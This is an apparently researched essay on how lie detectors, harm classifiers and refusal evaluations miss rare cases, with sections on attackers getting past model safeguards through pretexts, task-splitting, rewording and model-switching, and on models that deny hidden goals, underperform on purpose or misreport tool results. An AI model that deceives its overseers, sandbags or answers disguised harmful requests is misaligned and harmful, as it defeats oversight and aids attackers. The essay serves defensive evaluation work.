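The strongest evidence that a detector can catch unfamiliar lies comes from *Telling FIBS* by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They built a set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including conversations, deception games and misreported tool results. In nearly all of them, the transcript or common knowledge is enough to show that a statement is false. They used the set to train probes on activations from several layers, and some of the probes also combined information across many tokens.

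They then tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the transcript, such as a model's denial of a hidden goal. They used seven of the hidden traits from Cooney and colleagues' study and added a new one. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the model that deliberately did badly at maths. The probes also detected false answers to politically sensitive questions by models developed in China, with scores of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

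The low score for maths may come from the model rather than the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model doesn't necessarily believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. The score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

These results are much better than the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues' best probes reached on largely the same traits, but the training data may not fully explain the improvement. Simply comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying gave a median of 0.913 on the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe, so the new test may have been easier.

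The study also seems to contradict Hopkins and colleagues, who got no benefit from more varied data. In a separate test on agents with a hidden task, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that more data kept helping, up to about 153,000 examples. But they drew equally from all 28 sources at every size, so the test varied only the amount of data, not its variety. The two studies also used different detectors, and 28 sources is far more than the half of 12 settings that Hopkins and colleagues used.

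Both results are compatible with the narrower conclusion that, with enough data, a probe for false statements can recognise them in new settings, even when the transcript doesn't show that they are false. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly leave out misleading truths, and a denial of a hidden goal is a plain lie even if it is hard to verify.

### What a good AUROC can hide

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of bad cases a detector catches against the share of good cases it flags, across every possible threshold. A detector in use has only one threshold. If a company can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of good cases, only the part of the curve up to 1% matters to it, and that part contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector that catches no bad cases until it flags 1% of good cases, then catches all of them, has an AUROC of 0.99.

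A 1% limit on false alarms is not especially strict. If a service receives a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 9,990 harmless requests a day, about ten times the total number of harmful ones.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps for things like shopping, email and payments. They put the agents under pressure, such as an order from an authority or a corrupted file, and checked whether the agents' reports to the user were accurate. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for false alarms on 1% of ordinary turns, it caught only 18.9% of the runs with false claims. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. Only 37 runs had false claims, so these figures are rough. A run averages 16 turns, so the false-alarm rate per run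 is probably higher than the rate per turn.

How researchers calculate a threshold can matter as much as the probe. The team that introduced the Apollo probe reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set the threshold using individual tokens pooled across all the answers, although the method scores whole answers. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

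AUROC can also hide a rare kind of case completely. If a test contains several kinds of lie and one set of honest answers, the overall score is an average of the scores for each kind, weighted by how common each is:

AUROC = *p*₁ · AUROC₁ + *p*₂ · AUROC₂ + …

Here *p*₁ is the first kind's share of all lies. Suppose 96% of lies are typical. A detector that ranks all of these correctly but can only guess on the other 4% scores 0.96 · 1 + 0.04 · 0.5 = 0.98.

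*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a very similar case. Its detectors had overall scores of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the deceptive answers in the test came from models that had been told to deceive. The smaller model gave 271 of its 2,979 deceptive answers without being told to, and the larger one gave 122 of its 2,928. At the thresholds used, the detectors flagged only 9% of these spontaneous lies from the smaller model and 2% from the larger one.

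The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed are subtle. Some may be borderline. But a developer would presumably most want to catch subtle lies that nobody asked for, and the overall scores don't show how well the detector catches those.

### Harmful requests

Detectors for harmful requests have the same problem. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared his own probe with four published detectors. The test set contained 670 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones:

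| Detector | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

AUROC ranks the five detectors correctly but greatly understates the differences between them. ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter classifier, scores only 0.059 below WildGuard on AUROC, yet it misses about 70% of the harmful requests that WildGuard almost always catches.

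ShieldGemma's overall AUROC of 0.94 is a weighted average of its results against 500 ordinary harmless instructions and 250 look-alikes, which are harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Against the ordinary instructions, its AUROC was about 0.99 and it caught 80 to 95% of harmful requests, depending on their source. Against the look-alikes, its AUROC was about 0.83 and it caught only 15 to 31%.

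One per cent of 750 is only seven or eight requests. If more look-alikes than that get high scores, the threshold has to rise above those scores, which also puts it above the scores of most harmful requests. So atypical harmless cases can make a detector miss typical harmful ones. A detector can avoid this problem, since WildGuard caught at least 97.5% of harmful requests from every source, even against the look-alikes.

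In the same study, the probe caught fewer harmful requests when they came from an unfamiliar source. Llorente-Saguer fitted it to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a common benchmark, and 100 harmless ones. With a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary instructions, it caught 86.7% of new AdvBench requests but only 59.6% of those from HarmBench and 65.0% of those from JailbreakBench. The AUROC fell much less, from 0.992 on AdvBench to 0.961 on HarmBench and 0.963 on JailbreakBench. Some of the drop in detection may be because these two benchmarks are harder, since ShieldGemma also did worse on them than on AdvBench.

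A detector can separate harmful requests from ordinary ones by trivial differences between their sources. Every AdvBench request ended with a full stop and almost none of the ordinary instructions did, so a detector that used only the final punctuation would have had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything. His requests were all single messages in clean English, so even WildGuard's excellent result doesn't show how well it would detect harmful requests written in verse, in Latvian or over several messages.

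*Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on unusual kinds of harm. Its system, SafeSwitch, uses one probe to estimate the probability that a request is harmful and another to estimate the probability that the model will comply. If the product of the two probabilities is above 0.5, SafeSwitch steers the model towards refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the combined probes had an F1 score above 90% once the model had written three tokens. F1 is high only if a detector catches most of the bad cases and most of its alarms are correct.

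The researchers then broke the results down by the 45 categories of SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. Accuracy was lowest for environmental crimes, financial advice and religious promotion. The probes typically missed harmful requests that were on topics they did not treat as sensitive or that were placed among harmless requests. Their false alarms included questions about historical events and about violent games or films.

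Han and colleagues suggest that the weak categories may be rare in the text that language models learn from. This seems unlikely for money and religion, which people write about often. They are more likely to be atypical as harms, since few people would mention either if asked for an example of a dangerous request. But some of these requests are borderline, since people may reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse to give financial advice. Environmental crime is the better example of a real gap, because it is clearly harmful and the probes still handled it badly.

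## Do attackers exploit these gaps in practice?

Most of the failure rates reported so far are averages over a set of test requests. An average is fairly informative when requests arrive more or less at random, but attackers choose what they send. Someone who learns that a model handles one form of request badly can use that form every time.

### Why an average understates the risk

Suppose that 98% of the harmful requests a model receives are typical and that it gives an unsafe answer to 0.5% of them. The other 2% are atypical, and it gives an unsafe answer to 40% of those. The overall failure rate is

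0.98 · 0.5% + 0.02 · 40% = 1.29%

A developer might well release the model on the strength of that figure. But the chance of getting an unsafe answer depends heavily on which requests a person sends:

| Requests | One try | Five independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| The usual mix | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Always typical | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Always atypical | 40% | 92% |

Like a detector's overall AUROC, the average weights each form of request by how common it is. An attacker can use only the form the model handles worst, even if that form is too rare to affect the average much. The average is also a poor measure of progress, because a developer who eliminated every failure on typical requests would cut it from 1.29% to 0.8%, but the attacker would still succeed 40% of the time.

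The 92% comes from 1 − 0.6⁵, which assumes that the five tries are independent, but real tries are not. The model might answer any atypical request 40% of the time, so repeating a request would soon work. Or it might always answer 40% of atypical requests, perhaps those on certain subjects, and always refuse the rest. Repeating a refused request would then be useless, and the attacker's chance after five tries would still be 40%. Most models are presumably somewhere in between. Companies can also limit the number of tries by banning an account after a few suspicious requests.

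Attackers learn from their attempts. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) describes an attacker who asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a compromised system. Gemini declined, but it gave useful help after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. According to Google, the attacker kept using this pretext for several weeks, for phishing and other attacks.

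Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger search of this kind. A lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make the model reveal it. Claude rejected the vast majority, but even a 99% refusal rate would have left about 120 working techniques. The lab then built a larger campaign on the techniques that had worked. It wanted training data, but the procedure would be the same for dangerous instructions.

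### Demonstrations, accidents and misuse

The poems, folktales and translations in earlier sections are researchers' demonstrations. They show that a gap exists and roughly how wide it is, but not that anyone else exploits it.

Ordinary users can also run into a gap by accident. A Latvian speaker who asks about self-harm in Latvian may get an answer that the model would have withheld in English. The overall average is misleading for her too, because she writes in Latvian every time. No company seems to have published figures on how often this happens.

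Documented misuse is the most direct evidence about attackers. Nearly all of it comes from the companies whose models they used.

### What the threat reports describe

Anthropic's 2026 report covers about 40 operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included spies, criminals, propagandists, weapons developers and rival AI labs. The text describes no harmful requests written in verse, cipher or coded words. Many of the operators worked in Chinese, Persian or Russian, but these were apparently their own languages, and Anthropic doesn't blame language for any failure to refuse them.

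Another group came closest to using a linguistic trick when it extracted Claude's reasoning by telling the model to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Gemini, but those attackers wanted to copy the model's reasoning in languages other than English and were not using the languages as a disguise.

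Many of the operators in Anthropic's report got help from Claude by making harmful work look ordinary. All four groups that Anthropic caught developing weapons software divided the work among many sessions to hide its purpose. An Iranian group writing spyware broke its projects into web-development tasks that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine in ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the group split up the work.

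Other attackers changed the wording of their requests. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score radio journalists' articles partly on political grounds. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and kept the scoring. A company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia negotiated milder wording when Claude refused. Two Chinese surveillance operations told Claude to play an analyst working for the state. In a case linked to one of them, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

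These requests are atypical too, but their wording is unusual for being dull rather than poetic. Few people asked for an example of a harmful request would think of a scoring sheet for radio journalists. Experiments by Sorokoletova and colleagues suggested that verse works partly by removing explicit vocabulary, and neutral office prose removes it just as well.

Some unusual kinds of harm also got through. Claude refused when two Iranian surveillance units explicitly asked for profiles and propaganda, but it often helped them build surveillance software. Anthropic's biology filter blocked a grant application for making a known virus more transmissible, yet two projects on new toxins went largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices from making known weapons, so it did not cover new toxins. These projects may be borderline cases, since similar molecules could become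 painkillers, and Anthropic does not claim the scientists intended harm.

Google's published examples mostly involve false claims about who is asking or why. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* mentions an Iranian group that posed as university students. In a later case from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers told Gemini that it was a network security expert and that they were checking a device for vulnerabilities.

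flyingpenguin's *Mark of the Prompt*, a post on a security blog, objects that Google never showed that Gemini would have refused the same request without the story. This is a fair objection, because legitimate researchers check such devices all the time, and the story may have made no difference. The hacking-competition case is better evidence, since Gemini had refused before the attacker offered the pretext.

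Google reported in May 2026 that attackers had not yet achieved a breakthrough in bypassing the core security of leading models. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers were moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. Such systems could test unusual phrasings automatically, so older reports may be a poor guide to what attackers do next.

Some harmful work needs little disguise because each piece of it, such as a friendly message to a stranger or a political post, can look harmless on its own. Most of the eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are about scams and covert influence campaigns. In Anthropic's report, a Chinese app studio used more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps to talk to at least 25,000 people, who thought they were talking to humans. Claude stayed in character in nearly all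 the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, and the deception was not visible in any of them alone.

Attackers can also choose which model to use. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that attackers increasingly appeared to use several. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up on copying hacking skills from Claude Fable and turned to two other models because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. When Claude would refuse a request, a platform for virologists redirected it to a competitor's model. Switching models is probably easier than writing prompts in verse, especially for an operation that needs thousands of answers.

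### What the companies may miss

Companies report only the misuse that they detect, and unusual requests may be the hardest to detect. Anthropic used automated safeguards and its own investigations to find the 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If such safeguards learn mainly from typical misuse, they may also miss a harmful request that the model answers because it is written as a poem.

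Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of harmful operations rely on strange styles, and that a company detects 5% of these but 50% of the rest. Only about 1% of the operations it detects would then involve a strange style. If it published 40 detected operations chosen at random, there would be a 64% chance that none of them did.

The real detection rates are probably less lopsided. A long operation can involve thousands of messages, many of them plainly worded, and companies also look for signs unrelated to style, such as shared network addresses. At least two of Anthropic's investigations began with outside tips. Anthropic also picked its most notable and novel cases, so an operation that relied on poems would have been a strong candidate for inclusion.

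The reports are therefore reasonable evidence that large operations rarely depend on unusual styles. They are much weaker evidence about a lone user who asks a single question, perhaps as a poem, because one exchange leaves investigators little to find.

### Coded words on social platforms

Evasion has a longer history on social media. Chinese internet users write "river crab" for censorship because the Chinese word sounds like the word for "harmony", an official euphemism for censorship. TikTok users write "unalive" for "kill" because they expect the platform to suppress posts that contain the plain word. These substitutions take no technical skill, and people learn them from one another.

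*#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promoted eating disorders. After Instagram restricted the usual hashtags, users switched to misspelled versions, such as "thyghgapp" for "thigh gap", and the spellings became more elaborate over time. The communities that used these variants were more active, and their posts contained more about self-harm. A filter fitted to the original hashtags would therefore have missed some of the worst material.

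This record shows that many people will change their language to get past a filter when it is easy, and that a calibration set can quickly go out of date. But many people who write "unalive" are grieving or looking for help, so a platform that blocks the new word will silence them too.

The comparison with AI models is imperfect. A code word on a platform works only if other people understand it, so it has to become fairly popular, and moderators can then learn it too. An attacker prompting a language model could use a code that nobody else knows, because only the model has to interpret it.

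### Is the answer any use?

An answer obtained with a jailbreak may still be wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems. They then used eight jailbreaks to get answers and checked whether these were correct. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by up to 92%, and the drop varied a good deal between jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks did more than change a request's style or language, so verse or translation alone could reduce accuracy by less.

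A model that understands a language poorly can also give useless answers, as happened when Nawal and colleagues tested small models on harmful requests in low-resource languages. Larger models are less likely to have this problem, at least in languages they know well.

Less useful answers reduce the risk without removing it. In the example with the 40% success rate, suppose half of the unsafe answers are worthless. The attacker would still get useful help 20% of the time, which is 40 times the rate of unsafe answers to typical requests.

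It also matters whether the attacker can tell a good answer from a bad one. Code is comparatively easy to check. For example, a Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had AI agents rebuild its malware until security products no longer detected it. But someone with a wrong chemical procedure may not discover the mistake until the experiment fails, and even then may not know which step to correct.

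A filter that checks the model's answer is a further obstacle for attackers, because it doesn't depend on the style of the request. If a request written as a poem produces plain instructions for a weapon, the filter checks those instructions, not the poem. It would be less effective against the methods that attackers are known to use. When they divide spyware into small web-development tasks, each answer can look as harmless as the request.

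## How can an evaluation sample the rare cases on purpose?

Developers need to find the kinds of request that a model handles worst before attackers do. A random sample is poorly suited to this because it will contain few unusual requests. Testers can instead decide how many atypical cases they need, then collect, write or search for them.

### How many atypical prompts are enough?

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 random harmful prompts, of which 2% are atypical, and the model refuses all 20 atypical ones. If its true failure rate on atypical prompts is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

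*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*

| Atypical prompts, no failures | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A model that refuses all 20 atypical prompts in a test could still fail on up to about one atypical prompt in seven. If the 20 prompts were five each of verse, Latvian, photographs and unusual kinds of harm, the upper bound on the failure rate for each group would be 45%. Lowering the overall bound to 1% takes 300 atypical prompts, all refused, and a developer who sampled at random would need about 15,000 prompts to get that many.

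The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Three hundred light variations on one poem are worth far fewer than 300 tests.

### Strata from a concept hierarchy

One way to get enough atypical cases is to divide the concept into *strata*, defined subgroups whose results testers report separately:

1. Testers split the concept into kinds, and those into narrower kinds. Violence might include assault, poisoning and neglect, and neglect might include withholding food or medicine.
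2. They list the forms a request can take, such as plain prose, verse, Latvian or a photographed note. Kinds and forms together make a grid.
3. They choose the number of cases in each cell by the precision they need, however rare the cell is in real use.
4. They report each cell with its own uncertainty.

The number of prompts grows quickly with the size of the grid. Twenty kinds and ten forms make 200 cells, which would take 60,000 prompts at 300 per cell. With 30 per cell, the bound for a single cell is about 10%, but each form still has 600 prompts and each kind has 300. These totals can miss a weakness confined to one cell, such as poisoning in verse.

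People who write a hierarchy from memory will mostly think of typical kinds, so it helps to take the categories from an outside source. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tests whether moderation systems detect hostility towards social groups when it takes the form of a reasonable-sounding argument. It bases its seven broad domains partly on British equality guidance, and the subgroups within them on US Census definitions. The benchmark covers 28 target groups, and a limit of 300 cases per group kept the most common targets from dominating.

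However, some choices made the benchmark less likely to include rare cases. Su and colleagues dropped any group with fewer than 20 examples, which removed the rarest targets. Within each group, they kept the arguments that scored highest on a measure that partly favors text language models can easily predict. The benchmark therefore covers an atypical form of hate, but its examples of that form are probably fairly typical.

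### The same prompt in another form

Testers can also change one thing about each prompt they already have. The verse version of the MLCommons prompts does this, as do the descriptions in *EMMA* that avoid naming an object. Because every altered prompt has a plain counterpart, a difference in results can't come from a difference in subject.

The comparison should use the pairs and not only the two averages. Here is an invented result for 300 pairs:

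| | Altered version refused | Altered version answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain version refused** | 250 | 35 |
| **Plain version answered** | 5 | 10 |

The failure rate is 5% for plain prompts and 15% for altered ones. Only the 40 pairs with different outcomes help test whether the alteration matters, and they split 35 to 5. If the alteration made no difference, they should split about evenly, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about one in 700,000.

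A significant difference still doesn't show that verse is special, because models also react to ordinary rewording. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 309 harmful questions 25 times in plain language. The rewrites could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of answering harmfully was about one in a million, compared with 19% for the most dangerous rewrite.

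Testers should include several plain paraphrases of each prompt as a control. They should compare equal numbers of poems and paraphrases, because the most effective of 20 poems will look dangerous next to a single plain prompt even if verse has no effect.

### Functional tests

A *functional test* is a small set of cases that checks one specific ability, such as recognising a threat phrased as a question. The idea comes from software engineering. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, applied it to hate speech detectors:

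1. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations whose work relates to online hate. This produced 59 abilities to test.
2. They kept 29 that they could test with short English texts whose labels nobody would seriously dispute.
3. They wrote the texts, mostly from templates with a gap for the name of a group, so that each of seven groups appeared equally often.
4. For 11 of the tests, they wrote harmless texts that differ as little as possible from hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants".
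5. Five annotators labelled every text. The researchers removed the disputed ones and others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

The interviews are a good source of atypical cases, because people who deal with online hate every day have seen posts that a developer would not think of. Several interviewees mentioned that moderation systems remove posts that quote hate to condemn it.

The table shows how often two commercial detectors gave the right answer on some of the tests:

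| Test | Right answer | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred of a group | Hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Implicit insult to a group | Hateful | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Numbers in place of letters | Hateful | 68.2% | 16.2% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| "No [group] deserves to die" | Harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |

Perspective caught nearly all explicit hatred but missed almost a third of the texts with altered spelling. On the harmless texts, it seemed to react to hateful phrases whatever the sentence meant. SiftNinja did well on harmless texts only because it flagged so little. A detector that flags everything would have scored well on a test with no harmless counterparts.

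These detectors are old, and newer models have different weak points. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3's error rate was only 5.9% for hate with numbers in place of letters but 93.8% for quoted hate. Mistral still missed 42% of implicit insults.

Functional tests cannot always be translated. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out two of the original tests, on reclaimed slurs and on harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. A translated test will also miss forms of hate that exist only in the target language.

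### Why machine-written tests lean towards typical cases

Writing hundreds of cases for each stratum by hand is slow, so testers often have a language model write them. In the word-association experiment described earlier, the models' answers varied much less than people's, and one likely reason is how developers train the models.

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on human judgments of which of two answers is better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour familiar text even when it is no better. They write the reward that the model learns to pursue as

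reward = true quality + α · log π(*y*) + noise

where π(*y*) is the probability that the model gave to answer *y* before this further training. It serves as a measure of how typical the answer is. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct and checked whether the more probable answer also got the higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which model supplied the probabilities.

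When several answers are equally good, training on this reward raises their original probabilities to a power:

new probability ∝ π(*y*)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model asked for a violent scene originally wrote about a fight 80% of the time and about withheld medicine 20% of the time. If γ is 3, cubing these probabilities changes the ratio from 0.8 : 0.2 to 0.512 : 0.008, and withheld medicine falls to 1.5% of scenes. A tester who asks for 100 scenes can expect about one or two that involve withheld medicine.

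Asking for a single answer brings out the most typical one, so the proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask for several answers with their probabilities to get a wider spread. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and, according to *Verbalized Sampling*, recovered about two thirds of the diversity the model had before the further training. Testers can also ask only for answers with a low probability. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports the idea behind verbalized sampling with the finding in its title, that models describe a distribution better than they draw from it.

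*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) notes that proposals for making models' output more varied often fail to generalise. Even a model that fully regained its original variety would write about withheld medicine only 20% of the time, and almost never about rarer harms. Testers would still be sampling at random, so they need to ask for each stratum by name.

The loss of variety isn't universal either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too diverse for some datasets, so it helps to measure a test set's variety before trying to correct it.

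Lack of variety may also make a test too easy. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports that moderation models had an average F1 score of 0.92 on a machine-written version of HateCheck but performed poorly on human-annotated data. Some of that difference may come from noisier human labels.

### Searching for varied failures

All of these methods depend on someone naming the right strata, but an automated search can find failures that nobody listed. A program writes an attack, sends it to the model, has a judge score the answer and uses the score to write the next attack. If the score rewards only success, the program is likely to keep using the first weakness it finds.

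Tava (2026) measured this narrowing in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. He trained one language model to attack another and rewarded it only for success, while the defending model learned from the successful attacks. He measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks with the same goal, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. After 24 updates, this ratio was 0.61 to 0.63 in all three runs, a loss of almost 40%, while the attacker's success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

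In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level before falling, so a short search may not have this problem. Tava did not train an attacker with a different reward for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss of variety comes from rewarding only success.

A *quality-diversity* search looks for the best attack of each type. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) defines the types with a grid of risk categories and attack styles, so one cell might hold attacks about violent crime written in slang. Typically, the program alters an existing attack to fit another cell and keeps the new version if it works better than that cell's current attack. The search can therefore keep a slang attack even if role play works better overall.

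Varying the wording of prompts is not enough to reach rare cases. In the examples in *Active Attacks* (2025), earlier methods produce differently worded prompts that all belong to one category of harm. The paper's own method reached six of 11 categories, but the result doesn't show whether the model is safe in each of the other five or the search failed there.

A search should therefore report more than a count of successes. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also measures how many threat categories the search reached, how much its prompts differ from known ones, and whether each failure recurs on a new attempt. Experts check a stratified sample for false positives.

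### Estimating the probability of rare failures

A search can show that a model fails on some poems, but not how likely a failure is, because it deliberately favours prompts that cause failures. Several methods try to estimate small failure probabilities without running millions of tests.

Models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that a model has refused once may still get a harmful answer on another try. Angell and colleagues sent 313 plainly worded harmful questions to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most probable answer to each question, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

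To avoid generating 10,000 answers per prompt, they used *importance sampling*. They steered the model to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected for the steering by weighting each harmful answer:

estimated probability = (1/*k*) Σ [*p*(answer) / *q*(answer)], summed over the harmful answers among *k* samples

Here *p* is the probability of the answer under the normal model and *q* is its probability under the steered one. Suppose that harmful answers make up one in 10,000 normally and one in ten under steering, so each has a weight of about 0.001. Then 500 steered samples would contain about 50 harmful answers, and the estimate would be 50 · 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, the correct value. In the experiments, the method could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples.

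The method needs access to the model's weights, and it may be less reliable for atypical prompts. It steers the model with a refusal direction, and this kind of direction failed to control refusal in Bashkir. If steering does not make harmful answers to an atypical prompt more likely, 500 samples may contain none, in which case the estimate will be zero.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful answer. They measured the probability of a harmful answer for every test prompt and found that the highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability level that one prompt in *n* exceeds, then −log(−log *Q*(*n*)) rises roughly in a straight line with log *n*. They fitted this line to the ten test prompts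 with the highest probabilities and extended it to the larger set.

In practice, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the worst in 10,000 and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000.

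Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The prompts asked about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer.

The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as later ones, and atypical prompts can break this assumption. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is in verse and that verse is far more dangerous than prose. A test of 900 prompts has a 41% chance of containing no verse, in which case the fitted line would describe only prose. In these experiments, a language model wrote all the prompts for a given substance from one instruction, so they were probably fairly typical. Making a separate forecast for each stratum would help if the tester has thought of the right strata.

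*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) samples rare failures in stages. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model writes absurdly long answers. The tester sends 100 random prompts, keeps the ten with the longest answers and makes variations of them whose answers are at least as long. After another such round, 30 of the 100 current prompts produce answers that exceed the target length. Each of the two rounds kept a tenth of the prompts, so the estimated probability is 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.003.

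This method works without access to the model's weights, and the study applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, it needs a measure that increases gradually, such as length. A refusal is closer to all or nothing, so testers would first need a graded score for how near the model came to answering. The prompts are also artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

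### Risk by concept, channel and kind of prompt

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, offer a way to report such results for image generators. Instead of one score per model, they estimate a separate probability for each combination:

*R*(*k*, *m*, χ, *D*, π) = the probability that a picture contains concept *k*

The other letters stand for the model *m*, the input channel χ, the distribution of prompts *D* and any intervention π. The evaluation covered 64 concepts, including 16 harmless controls, and three versions of Stable Diffusion. The channel was either a typed prompt or an artificial word like those that personalisation tools learn from photographs. The prompts came in standard, shifted and obfuscated versions.

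Before any intervention, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the sensitive concepts in 32% of pictures from standard typed prompts and 58% of pictures from artificial words. With the intervention, these rates fell to 14% and 29%. Typed prompts meant to get around the intervention succeeded 11% of the time in standard form and 19% when obfuscated. Testing only standard typed prompts would have missed the higher rates. However, the study doesn't specify the intervention, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular erasure method.

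Averages over a family of concepts, such as copyrighted ones, also hid the worst cases. For every model and channel, the most vulnerable tenth of concepts had much higher failure rates than the median concept. Single concepts are harder to measure because each combination has only 50 pictures from five prompt templates. Zero failures in 50 independent pictures would still leave an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, and pictures from the same template are not fully independent.

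Xu and colleagues also checked whether an automatic judge's scores worked as probabilities. If the judge gives a group of pictures a score of 0.7, people should find the concept in about 70% of them. The table shows the average gap between the two, before and after a correction fitted to human labels:

| Model, channel and prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, typed, standard | 0.114 | 0.051 |
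| SD 1.5, artificial word, standard | 0.143 | 0.064 |
| SD 2.1, typed, shifted | 0.129 | 0.061 |
| SD 2.1, artificial word, obfuscated | 0.176 | 0.081 |
| SDXL, typed, standard | 0.091 | 0.039 |
| SDXL, artificial word, obfuscated | 0.161 | 0.074 |

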